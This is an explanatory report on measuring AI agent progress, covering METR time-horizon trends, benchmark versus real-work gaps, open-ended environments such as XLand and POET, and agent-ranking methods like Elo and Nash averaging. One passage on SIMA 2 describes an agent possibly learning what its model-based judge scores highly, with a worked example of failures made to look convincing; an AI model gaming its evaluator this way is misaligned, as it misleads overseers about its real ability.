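| Models included | Doubling time with the old 170 tasks | Doubling time with the new 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days (old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Errors of this kind change the slope of the trend line because they alter the models' estimates by different factors. The choice of period affects the doubling time even more. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of less than fourfold a year, while one of 89 days means growth of about 17-fold. A doubling time is therefore incomplete without the tasks and period used to estimate it.

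A steady doubling time also does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability, because each doubling of human time may not be an equal step in difficulty for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, and a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take a few minutes. Elsewhere, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent's ability improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would grow quickly over the first range and more slowly over the second.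 Fithian recommends publishing plots of this relation alongside the horizons, particularly as longer tasks are added.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title includes the claim that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The longer tasks addressed the limit of the earlier set, which had made estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

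Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. It also reports that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which means tenfold growth in a year. This doubling time falls between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it shows continued rapid growth but not, by itself, a change of pace.

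A working week is also longer than Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, expected in January. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was then 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR uses, and doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a length like that.

METR separately tested models' judgement on work relevant to automating AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America gives no horizon for either task, and one seems hard to calculate without first agreeing on what counts as success. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the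 move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Checkable tasks and real work

The main objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are too clean. They come with full instructions, require no knowledge of an existing project and have results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that only a person can judge. METR has repeatedly made this point itself. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance fell substantially when people reviewed the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

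Training makes the gap harder to close because developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in coding and mathematics. They could also train on any task that METR can score automatically. According to the researcher's note for METR, to avoid overestimating real performance at all, a benchmark would need more realistic checkable tasks than the AI companies themselves have built.

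Horizons also differ greatly between fields. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. The note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours of work. The researcher could not explain this result. It is evidence against human time as a general measure of difficulty, even within software.

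Tests on real work also show that a model can lead on benchmarks without meeting an employer's standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

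OpenAI has published data on how its agents perform in its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August 2026, and success rates generally rose. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success rate depends heavily on whether those tasks count. If agents completed 80% of tasks of this length but needed help with just over half of those they completed, they completed fewer than 40% alone, and their unaided 50% horizon would be under four hours. METR's tasks include no conversation with a person along the way, so its horizons correspond to counting only unaided successes.

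Naam (2026) used OpenAI's figures from November and figures from Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons are badly misleading. Extending METR's trend to 1 September 2026 gave the best model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, while the central estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The METR figure was therefore 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

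These ratios are less reliable than they look. The 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, not a METR measurement. Tasks that nobody could complete also shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks given to the agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β = 0.6 are impossible, its success rate cannot exceed 85%. To reach 80% overall, it must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. Its 80% horizon drops from 71 minutes to 7, while its 50% horizon drops only from 12 hours to 6.6. Impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum, could account for a large part of the gap without any difference in the agent's ability. But real research includes impossible tasks, and a manager who cannot identify them in advance will see the lower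 success rate.

A large gap would not invalidate the trend. If horizons on real work were always one thirtieth of those on METR's tasks, the two would have the same doubling time, just as a common error in the human times cancels out. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, based on OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Four months is a short period, and researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. In support of its trend, METR found broadly similar growth rates across nine benchmarks in fields including science, robotics and self-driving, but benchmarks share the features that critics object to. Giving successive models the same real projects, with the same people judging the results, would show whether horizons on real work grow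 at a different rate from those on METR's tasks.

Even an accurate horizon for real work would not show how much agents speed up research. According to the note for METR, evaluators would also have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot measure horizons at such high success rates, because a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no agent could reach 99% at any length, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

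## Progress in environments that keep producing new tasks

METR had to build longer tasks when agents outgrew its old ones. In an open-ended environment, which has no fixed list of tasks and no final goal, a program can keep generating new tasks for as long as the agent improves. But researchers then can't score the agent on every task. They also have to separate the agent's ability across all the tasks the environment could produce from the novelty of what it is producing. An agent can keep improving at familiar tasks after new challenges stop appearing, and a program can keep producing varied tasks that teach agents nothing. Two systems from 2020 and 2021 are still useful examples of how to measure ability and novelty, although their agents were much simpler than today's.

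### Why rewards from different games cannot be averaged

DeepMind built XLand in 2021 to train agents on a huge range of games in simulated 3D worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues) defines a task as a landscape with objects in it, a goal for each player, and the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earns one point for every time step when its goal is met, and a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. More than 10³⁷ two-player games are possible with about 200 relations and goals that offer three alternatives of three relations each.

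Points aren't comparable across games. An agent that only has to pick up a sphere beside it can collect almost 900 points, while one that must take an object from a strong opponent might collect ten even with perfect play. An average of the raw points therefore mostly reflects the games that offer the most points. Dividing each score by the best possible score for that game would fix this, but an average would still hide failures, since an agent that scores nothing on 5% of the tasks loses only five percentage points. An agent's worst score would reveal these failures, but it would be zero for every agent if even one task were impossible.

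### Percentiles instead of an average

Nobody knows the best possible score for each game, so Stooke and colleagues estimate it from the agents they already have. For each goal, they measure an agent's average reward over many worlds against the co-players that lower it most. They then consider mixtures of these agents, where a mixture picks one agent at random with fixed probabilities. The normalising value is the highest such reward that any mixture can guarantee, and an agent's normalised score is its own reward divided by this value.

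They then sort the agent's normalised scores from lowest to highest and record the percentiles from 0 to 50, which gives 51 numbers. Agent A counts as better than agent B only if

pₖ(A) ≥ pₖ(B) for every k from 0 to 50, and pₖ(A) > pₖ(B) for at least one k

where pₖ is the k-th percentile. This condition is called Pareto dominance. In other words, an improvement must raise some percentile and lower none.

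Suppose that three agents play five tasks. The table gives their rewards, with normalised scores in brackets:

| Task | Best known reward | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 720 (0.9) | 400 (0.5) | 800 (1.0) |
| 2 | 600 | 480 (0.8) | 300 (0.5) | 600 (1.0) |
| 3 | 400 | 240 (0.6) | 200 (0.5) | 120 (0.3) |
| 4 | 50 | 20 (0.4) | 25 (0.5) | 5 (0.1) |
| 5 | 10 | 2 (0.2) | 5 (0.5) | 0 (0.0) |
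| Average | | 292 (0.58) | 186 (0.50) | 305 (0.48) |

With five tasks, the lowest, second-lowest and middle scores are the 0th, 25th and 50th percentiles, and the others lie on straight lines between them:

| Percentile | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Agent C has the highest average reward, but A and B both beat it at every percentile compared. Its two perfect scores lie above the median, so they do not count. Stooke and colleagues chose this cut-off because they wanted an expert at fewer than half of the games to rank below an agent with broad ability. A and B cannot be ranked against each other, since B is better at the two lower percentiles and A is better at the median. Averaging the normalised scores would have put A ahead and hidden its weakness on tasks 4 and 5.

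The method still depends on the choice of tasks. Without tasks 4 and 5, A would dominate B. Sorting the scores also discards which task each score came from. If an agent's scores on tasks 1 and 5 were swapped, its percentiles would stay the same, although it would have lost one ability and gained another. An agent can therefore get worse at a particular task even when Pareto dominance shows that none of its percentiles fell.

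### Measuring against moving targets

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents and added the best agent of each generation to the group used to calculate the normalising values. If the best known reward for a task rises from 400 to 600, an agent that still earns 240 sees its normalised score fall from 0.6 to 0.4, even though the agent hasn't changed. Percentiles based on these changing values can rank agents at one moment, but they cannot show how much ability has risen over training.

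The training tasks changed too. For each proposed task, a program ran ten attempts by the agent and ten by a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high but usually beat the random player by a set margin, and if the random player did badly. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent dominated another, judged only on the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their scores, a copy of the better agent replaced the worse one, with slightly altered thresholds. Because the tasks became harder as the agents improved, an agent's reward during training could stay flat while its ability grew.

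A fixed test set solves this problem. It had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks that were absent from training. The tasks, co-players and normalising values stayed the same for all five generations, so a higher score had to come from a change in the agent:

| Result on the test set | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
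|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile of normalised score | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because scores on the test set are normalised against a fixed group of earlier agents, which the final agent often beat. Part of the rise at the 10th percentile comes from a change of objective. The first two generations were rewarded for reaching a goal and then undoing it, to encourage exploration, and only later generations trained to keep the goal satisfied.

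The final agent earned nothing on 5% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined these and found that a human could not have solved them either. Most required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent therefore earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, though one successful step out of 900 is enough to count. In a separate experiment, removing the program that selected training tasks cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, more than removing any other component did.

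Held-out tasks show that the agent did not simply memorise its training games, but not how it would handle tasks outside the range of the program that generated both sets. The researchers therefore also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points on them, at least 65% of what a perfect player could earn. It failed a task that required building a ramp across a chasm because it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained an inescapable pit. It also failed a task in which it had to lead another player to a particular floor, with that player following it, but learned to do so after about 30 minutes of extra training on that task.

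### Counting new challenges

An environment with a huge number of possible tasks may not keep producing new challenges for long. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because of limits in both the tasks and the agent's network.

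In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues tried to measure novelty in artificial life, the simulation of evolution on computers. Their evolutionary activity statistics track how long the components of an evolving population, such as genes, persist. A component that lasts has probably proved useful, so a steady flow of new lasting components suggests that evolution is still producing useful novelty. Hughes and colleagues point out that such measures are largely specific to biological evolution. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang, Lehman and colleagues called Bedau's work thought-provoking but considered the problem unsolved, and proposed a count suited to learning agents.

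POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains agents to cross them. It starts with an easy course and one untrained agent, and then repeats three steps:

- When an agent does well enough on its own course, the program makes random changes to that course. It discards the new versions that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents, and keeps the most novel of the rest, each with its own agent.
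- It trains every agent on its own course.
- From time to time, it tries agents on one another's courses and replaces an agent if a newcomer does better.

The enhanced version keeps up to 40 active courses and moves the oldest to an archive when it adds more. It measures a course's novelty by how the course ranks the agents. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first on a course with high stumps. The program converts the ranks to numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. If three agents have the values 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground and the opposite values on the stumps, the distance between the courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. A hilly course that ranks the agents in the same order as flat ground has a distance of zero from it, however different it looks. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar courses.

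Wang and colleagues measure the progress of the whole process by the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS). A course counts if it meets two conditions:

1. When the program creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
2. Some agent in the run eventually solves it.

Suppose a run creates ten courses, of which three are too easy for the existing agents and two remain unsolved. The count rises by five. Leaving out the easy courses excludes repetition, and leaving out the unsolved ones stops the program from getting credit for impossible courses.

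Wang and colleagues compared the original and enhanced versions of POET over five runs each. The original's count rose about as fast at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations but was still growing almost linearly at 60,000. One run of the enhanced version took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The comparison changed both the algorithm and the way the program describes a course. The original used a few settings, such as stump height and gap width, so it could make only a few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version used small neural networks that output the height of the ground at each point and can grow to describe more detailed landscapes. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited descriptions. Separate tests with the old descriptions support this explanation, because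 the new novelty measure produced the same range of courses as the old one while using 82% more computation. But the new measure also works on landscapes for which nobody has listed the relevant features.

A rising count would mean little if the new courses were easy, so the researchers chose 15 courses from different stages of the runs and trained new agents on them directly, with as much computation as POET had used. They also tried raising each landscape gradually from flat ground to its full height. Both methods did much worse than POET on courses from the middle and end of the runs. The comparison favours POET, since the researchers chose only courses it had already solved, but it shows that the later courses were hard for standard methods.

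ANNECS still depends on the thresholds for "too easy" and "too hard", and it counts a small new difficulty the same as a large one. Its value also depends on how many courses the program tries in each iteration, so the point where the curve flattens is more informative than its height. No finite run can show that the curve will never flatten.

### Novelty and learnability for an observer

Counting new tasks requires a definition of "new". In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. They acknowledge that trivial processes can meet this definition. For example, an agent that must count to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on always has new goals, unless the observer requires a more interesting kind of novelty.

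Hughes and colleagues specify what the observer does. The observer watches a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything the system produces, such as courses, game strategies or scientific papers. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts artifact T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
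- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Novelty means that an observer who stopped learning today would find some later artifacts harder and harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always helps. These errors fit both conditions:

| Artifacts seen | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
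|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row and shrink down each column. A television showing random noise fails the test because, once the observer has learned the odds of each pixel value, the error is the same for every future picture. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the pictures stay surprising, but earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one, so it fails on learnability. Counting also fails once the observer has recognised the pattern, because every later number is predictable.

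The conditions are too strict to check literally. In a finite run, nothing follows the last artifact, so the novelty condition cannot hold for it. The learnability condition fails if one extra observation makes one prediction slightly worse. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows such exceptions with small probability. They call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition up to some time limit, and they put AdA's limit at about one month.

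### Whether dependence on an observer is a defect

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues consider its successive strategies open-ended for expert human players, who found its moves surprising but could improve by studying them. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new, and an average player would eventually stop learning because the moves would become too strange to understand. Some researchers conclude from such examples that nobody can make objective claims about open-endedness.

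Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, researchers can test the claim by measuring how well that observer predicts the artifacts. They also require the observer to choose the measure of error without knowledge of the system, because a favourable measure could make almost any system pass. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree.

Their reply is convincing as far as the definition goes. A local learning coefficient depends on the data used to estimate it, and a time horizon depends on the tasks, but both measurements can be repeated if the report names the data or tasks used. ANNECS also depends on an observer, because a course is new only relative to the agents that the run has already produced. The same course could count as new in one run but not in another with different agents.

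In practice, a human observer learns from the first test, so cannot take it again in the same state, and also forgets. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads ever more complex Wikipedia articles, eventually forgets what a derivative is, and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. The articles then stop being learnable because of the reader's memory. A program makes a more repeatable observer if researchers keep a copy of its initial state and publish the measure of error. They could then run several such programs on the same sequence. If novelty levels off at about the same point for all of them, the result does not depend much on the choice of observer; otherwise, it describes the observer as much as the system.

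### Agents in generated worlds

More recent agents start from foundation models, large models trained on broad data, and some now act in worlds that another model generates. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent based on the company's Gemini model and trained to play 3D video games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. The team measured the share of tasks the agent completed, which avoids comparing rewards from different games. Where possible, a program checked the state of the game or read messages on the screen. For other tasks, five people judged each video of the agent playing.

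The team tested generalisation on two games absent from the agent's game training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. Gemini's training data probably included a lot about Minecraft, so the team also used ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. It was difficult to compare the agent fairly with people, because they learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. The team therefore counted only first attempts, on which new players completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored badly, so similar success rates would not mean similar abilities.

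Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, generates realistic worlds that a player can move around in from a text description. It can supply new environments without limit, but unlike XLand it gives the evaluator no list of object positions from which to calculate a score. The team's first tests of SIMA 2 in these worlds were only qualitative. In a later experiment, Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on those scored attempts. After training in city scenes, the agent scored higher on nearly all of the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also scored higher on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes.

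The team used the same approach in ASKA. At first, the agent reached the success threshold of 50 points on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it reached the threshold on all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players. But the Gemini-based model that supplied the training rewards also measured the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned what this model scores highly.

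Suppose an agent truly succeeds half the time, and the judge that scores it accepts 90% of its successes and 20% of its failures. The measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. If training makes the failures look more convincing, so that the judge accepts 60% of them, the measured rate rises to 75% even though the agent still succeeds only half the time. Testing the agent in new worlds does not remove this error if the same judge scores it there.

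The team had checked the judge's scoring rules against human preferences on a small set of videos. A separate test, in which a person gave the agent instructions for advancing through the game ASKA, provides better evidence that the improvement was real. After training itself on tasks that Gemini also proposed, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so this result does not depend on Gemini's scores. The Genie 3 results have no comparable test, and the obvious check would be to have people rate a sample of the videos.

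### Language models as judges of novelty

Hughes and colleagues also suggest using language models to judge novelty and learnability, because these models have learned human ideas of what is interesting. A model can review far more artifacts than a person can. But the definition requires an observer who learns from the sequence. A model with fixed weights that sees one artifact at a time has no record of the earlier ones, so it could judge the same idea to be new each time it appears. Including the earlier artifacts in its input helps until the input becomes too long. Replacing the judge with a newer version also changes the measure.

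Some current tests of novelty avoid the problem by measuring only the diversity within a batch of answers. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) uses the benchmark NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers among k answers to the same request. If a model writes ten different stories today and the same ten tomorrow, it gets a perfect score both times, although the second batch contains nothing new. The score also depends on the material in the model's input, since the paper's method raised GPT-4o mini's score by 28% without retraining the model.

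The novelty of even a single text is hard to measure. *GENIE* (2026) found that existing measures either respond to unrelated properties that sometimes accompany novelty or are sensitive to word choice. An old plot in unusual language could therefore pass as original. *GENIE* poses questions about features relevant to the task and compares the answers for different texts. For a story, the questions might be who causes the conflict and how it ends, so two versions of the same plot in different words would get the same answers. This shows in which respects a text is new, but the result depends on which questions the method uses.

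## Ranking agents when no order from best to worst exists

XLand's percentiles reveal failures that an average would hide. Averages have a further weakness when agents play against one another, because the opponents then make up the test. Suppose that three agents play rock-paper-scissors, and each always makes the same move. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, each agent averages 1/2 against the other two. Then someone enters an exact copy of the rock agent:

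| Agent | Average with three agents | Average with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy of rock | | 1/2 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Scissors | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If a second copy of rock enters a rock-paper-scissors tournament, paper seems the strongest agent and scissors the weakest, although no agent has changed. A second copy of scissors would have put rock first. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so the agents have no order from best to worst, and any order in a ranking comes from the choice of entrants. Near-copies are common in practice because developers often enter several versions of one model.

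### Elo ratings and transitivity

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, describe the Elo rating as the most common way to compare agents. Arpad Elo designed it for chess. It gives each player one number, r, and predicts that A beats B with probability

1/(1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A 100-point lead in Elo rating predicts a win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. With a common setting, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss. The formula resembles the latent ability models that statisticians fit to fixed test questions, with an opponent in place of the question.

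Rating each player with a single number, as Elo does, implies a strong form of transitivity in which odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C must be 9 to 1. Real results can break this rule even when the agents have a clear order. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds from the first two results gives A only a 57% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C 63% of the time, because most of the games that determine the ratings involve B.

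Cycles cause worse errors. Elo ratings settle at values where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs of the four rock-paper-scissors agents play equally often, paper ends up 92 points above rock, and scissors ends up 92 points below rock. Elo then predicts that paper beats scissors 74% of the time, although paper always loses to scissors.

### Separating the order from the cycle

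Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they cannot. They start from the log odds, Aᵢⱼ = log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)), where pᵢⱼ is the share of games that agent i wins against agent j. Each agent's rating rᵢ is the average of its log odds against all the agents, counting 0 for itself. Then

Aᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Cᵢⱼ

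The difference in ratings is the transitive part, and the remainder, Cᵢⱼ, is the cyclic part. Suppose that agents X, Y and Z have these results, which give them ratings of 1, 0 and −1:

| Pair | Win rate of the first agent | Log odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 88% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y against Z | 88% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z against X | 27% | −1 | −2 | 1 |

X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, so these agents have an order from best to worst. The cyclic part changes only the margins. If it were larger than 2, Z would beat X and no such order would exist. Elo can match every win rate only if the cyclic part is zero.

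Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle in published results for eight Go programs. One version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version, the second version won all of its games against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo ratings for the eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairs. The researchers then gave each program two extra numbers to describe its place in a cycle, and the extended rating predicted the right favourite every time. Some improvement was to be expected, because the extended rating uses three numbers for each program and there were only 28 pairs to fit. Lanctot and colleagues point out that copies of an agent still distort the extended rating.

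### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Nash averaging, the other method Balduzzi and colleagues propose, is meant to keep copies of an agent from skewing the results. It uses a game in which two players each pick an agent, possibly at random with fixed probabilities, and the two agents then compete. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. If the agents are rock, paper and scissors, both players pick each one a third of the time at equilibrium, because an opponent could exploit any other probabilities.

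When someone adds the second rock, the two rocks share rock's third. Every way of sharing it is an equilibrium, so Nash averaging takes the most even one (the one with the highest entropy) and gives each rock a weight of 1/6. An agent's score is its average result against all the agents, itself included, with these weights. Paper draws with itself, beats the two rocks and loses to scissors, so its score is

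1/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2

Rock and scissors also score 1/2, as they did before the copy was added. If one agent beats all the others, the method gives it all the weight and scores the others by their results against it.

The same idea works for agents and tasks. One player picks an agent, and the other picks the task on which that agent will score lowest. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to published results for 20 agents, including a human player and a program that acted at random, on 54 Atari video games. They first rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 to 1. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari, and that the benchmark contained too many games that suited the programs.

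To see how such a tie can arise, suppose that a program scores 1.0 on nine games and 0.2 on a tenth, while a human scores 0.4 on the nine and 0.8 on the tenth. The plain average is 0.92 for the program and 0.44 for the human. At the equilibrium, the tenth game has half of the weight and the other nine share the rest, so both have a weighted average of 0.6. The tie on Atari therefore shows that the human was still better than the leading programs at some games, but not that they were equal overall. DeepMind's Agent57 outperformed the Atari human benchmark in 2020.

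### Objections to Nash averaging

Putting half of the weight on one game helps someone looking for a program's weaknesses, but not someone who wants to use the program for all ten games. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control of the weights away from the user. Lanctot and colleagues add that the method may judge agents on only a few of the available tasks, needs comparable scores across tasks, and can give results that depend heavily on which agents take part.

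Small changes in results can also cause large changes in the scores. Suppose that X beats Y 82% of the time, Y beats Z 82% of the time, and X and Z are almost even. If Z wins 50.1% of its games against X, the three form a cycle and all score 50%. If X wins 50.1% instead, it beats both of the others and takes all the weight, and Y's score falls to 18%, its win rate against X. Telling these two cases apart would take about a million games between X and Z.

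Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game have the same value. In other games, the values can differ, and researchers have to choose an equilibrium. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. Finding even one equilibrium can also take an impractical amount of computation.

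### Ranking by simulated evolution

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replace the equilibrium with a model of evolution. In the simplest version, all m members of a population use the same agent until one of them switches to another at random. Members tend to copy whoever scores better, so the new agent either takes over the population or dies out before the next switch. If it scores d more than the old agent, it takes over with probability

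(1 − e^(−αd))/(1 − e^(−mαd))

α sets how strongly more successful agents spread through the population. An agent's rating is the long-run share of time the population spends using it, which is 1/3 for each agent in rock-paper-scissors. In games with several roles, each role has its own population, so the method can handle any number of players and does not require a zero-sum game. Each value of α gives exactly one set of ratings. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the order of the agents stops changing.

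Adding a copy of an agent can still change the ratings, however. With a second rock and a high α, the formula gives paper a rating of 2/5 and each of the other three agents 1/5. Two agents, rather than one, can now replace scissors, so the population moves away from scissors twice as fast.

### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter whose ballot lists the agents in order of their performance. This needs no common scale for the scores, and the evaluator can give important tasks more votes. Voting theorists have already worked out which methods have which properties, and three of these matter most for evaluation:

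- Condorcet consistency: an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of votes comes first.
- Clone consistency: adding near-copies of an agent does not change the ranking.
- Population consistency: if two separate sets of tasks both put the same agent first, so does the combined set.

Elo doesn't always give the highest rating to an agent that usually beats every other agent. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, B wins more games than A and gets a higher rating, although it usually loses to A. Some evaluators might accept this, because B is much better than A at beating C. A Condorcet-consistent method always puts A first.

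No deterministic voting method has both the first and the third property. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which have all three properties because they assign probabilities to the agents instead of naming a single winner. These probabilities are an equilibrium of the game used in Nash averaging, with vote margins in place of scores. To get a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the calculation for the remaining agents.

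The ballots omit the margin within each task, so winning by one point counts as much as winning by fifty. Each copy of a task also counts as an extra vote. Lanctot and colleagues defend counting copies, because otherwise evaluators could not give one task more weight than another.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, extend protection against copies to games with any number of players, whether or not they are zero-sum. Their method uses coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose that a mediator draws a combination of choices, s, with probability σ(s), and tells each player which choice to make. The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and always making one particular choice. The rating of a choice a is the average gain from doing exactly that:

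r(a) = Σ σ(s)[G(a, s′) − G(s)]

Here G is the player's payoff and s′ stands for the other players' choices. At an equilibrium, no rating is above zero.

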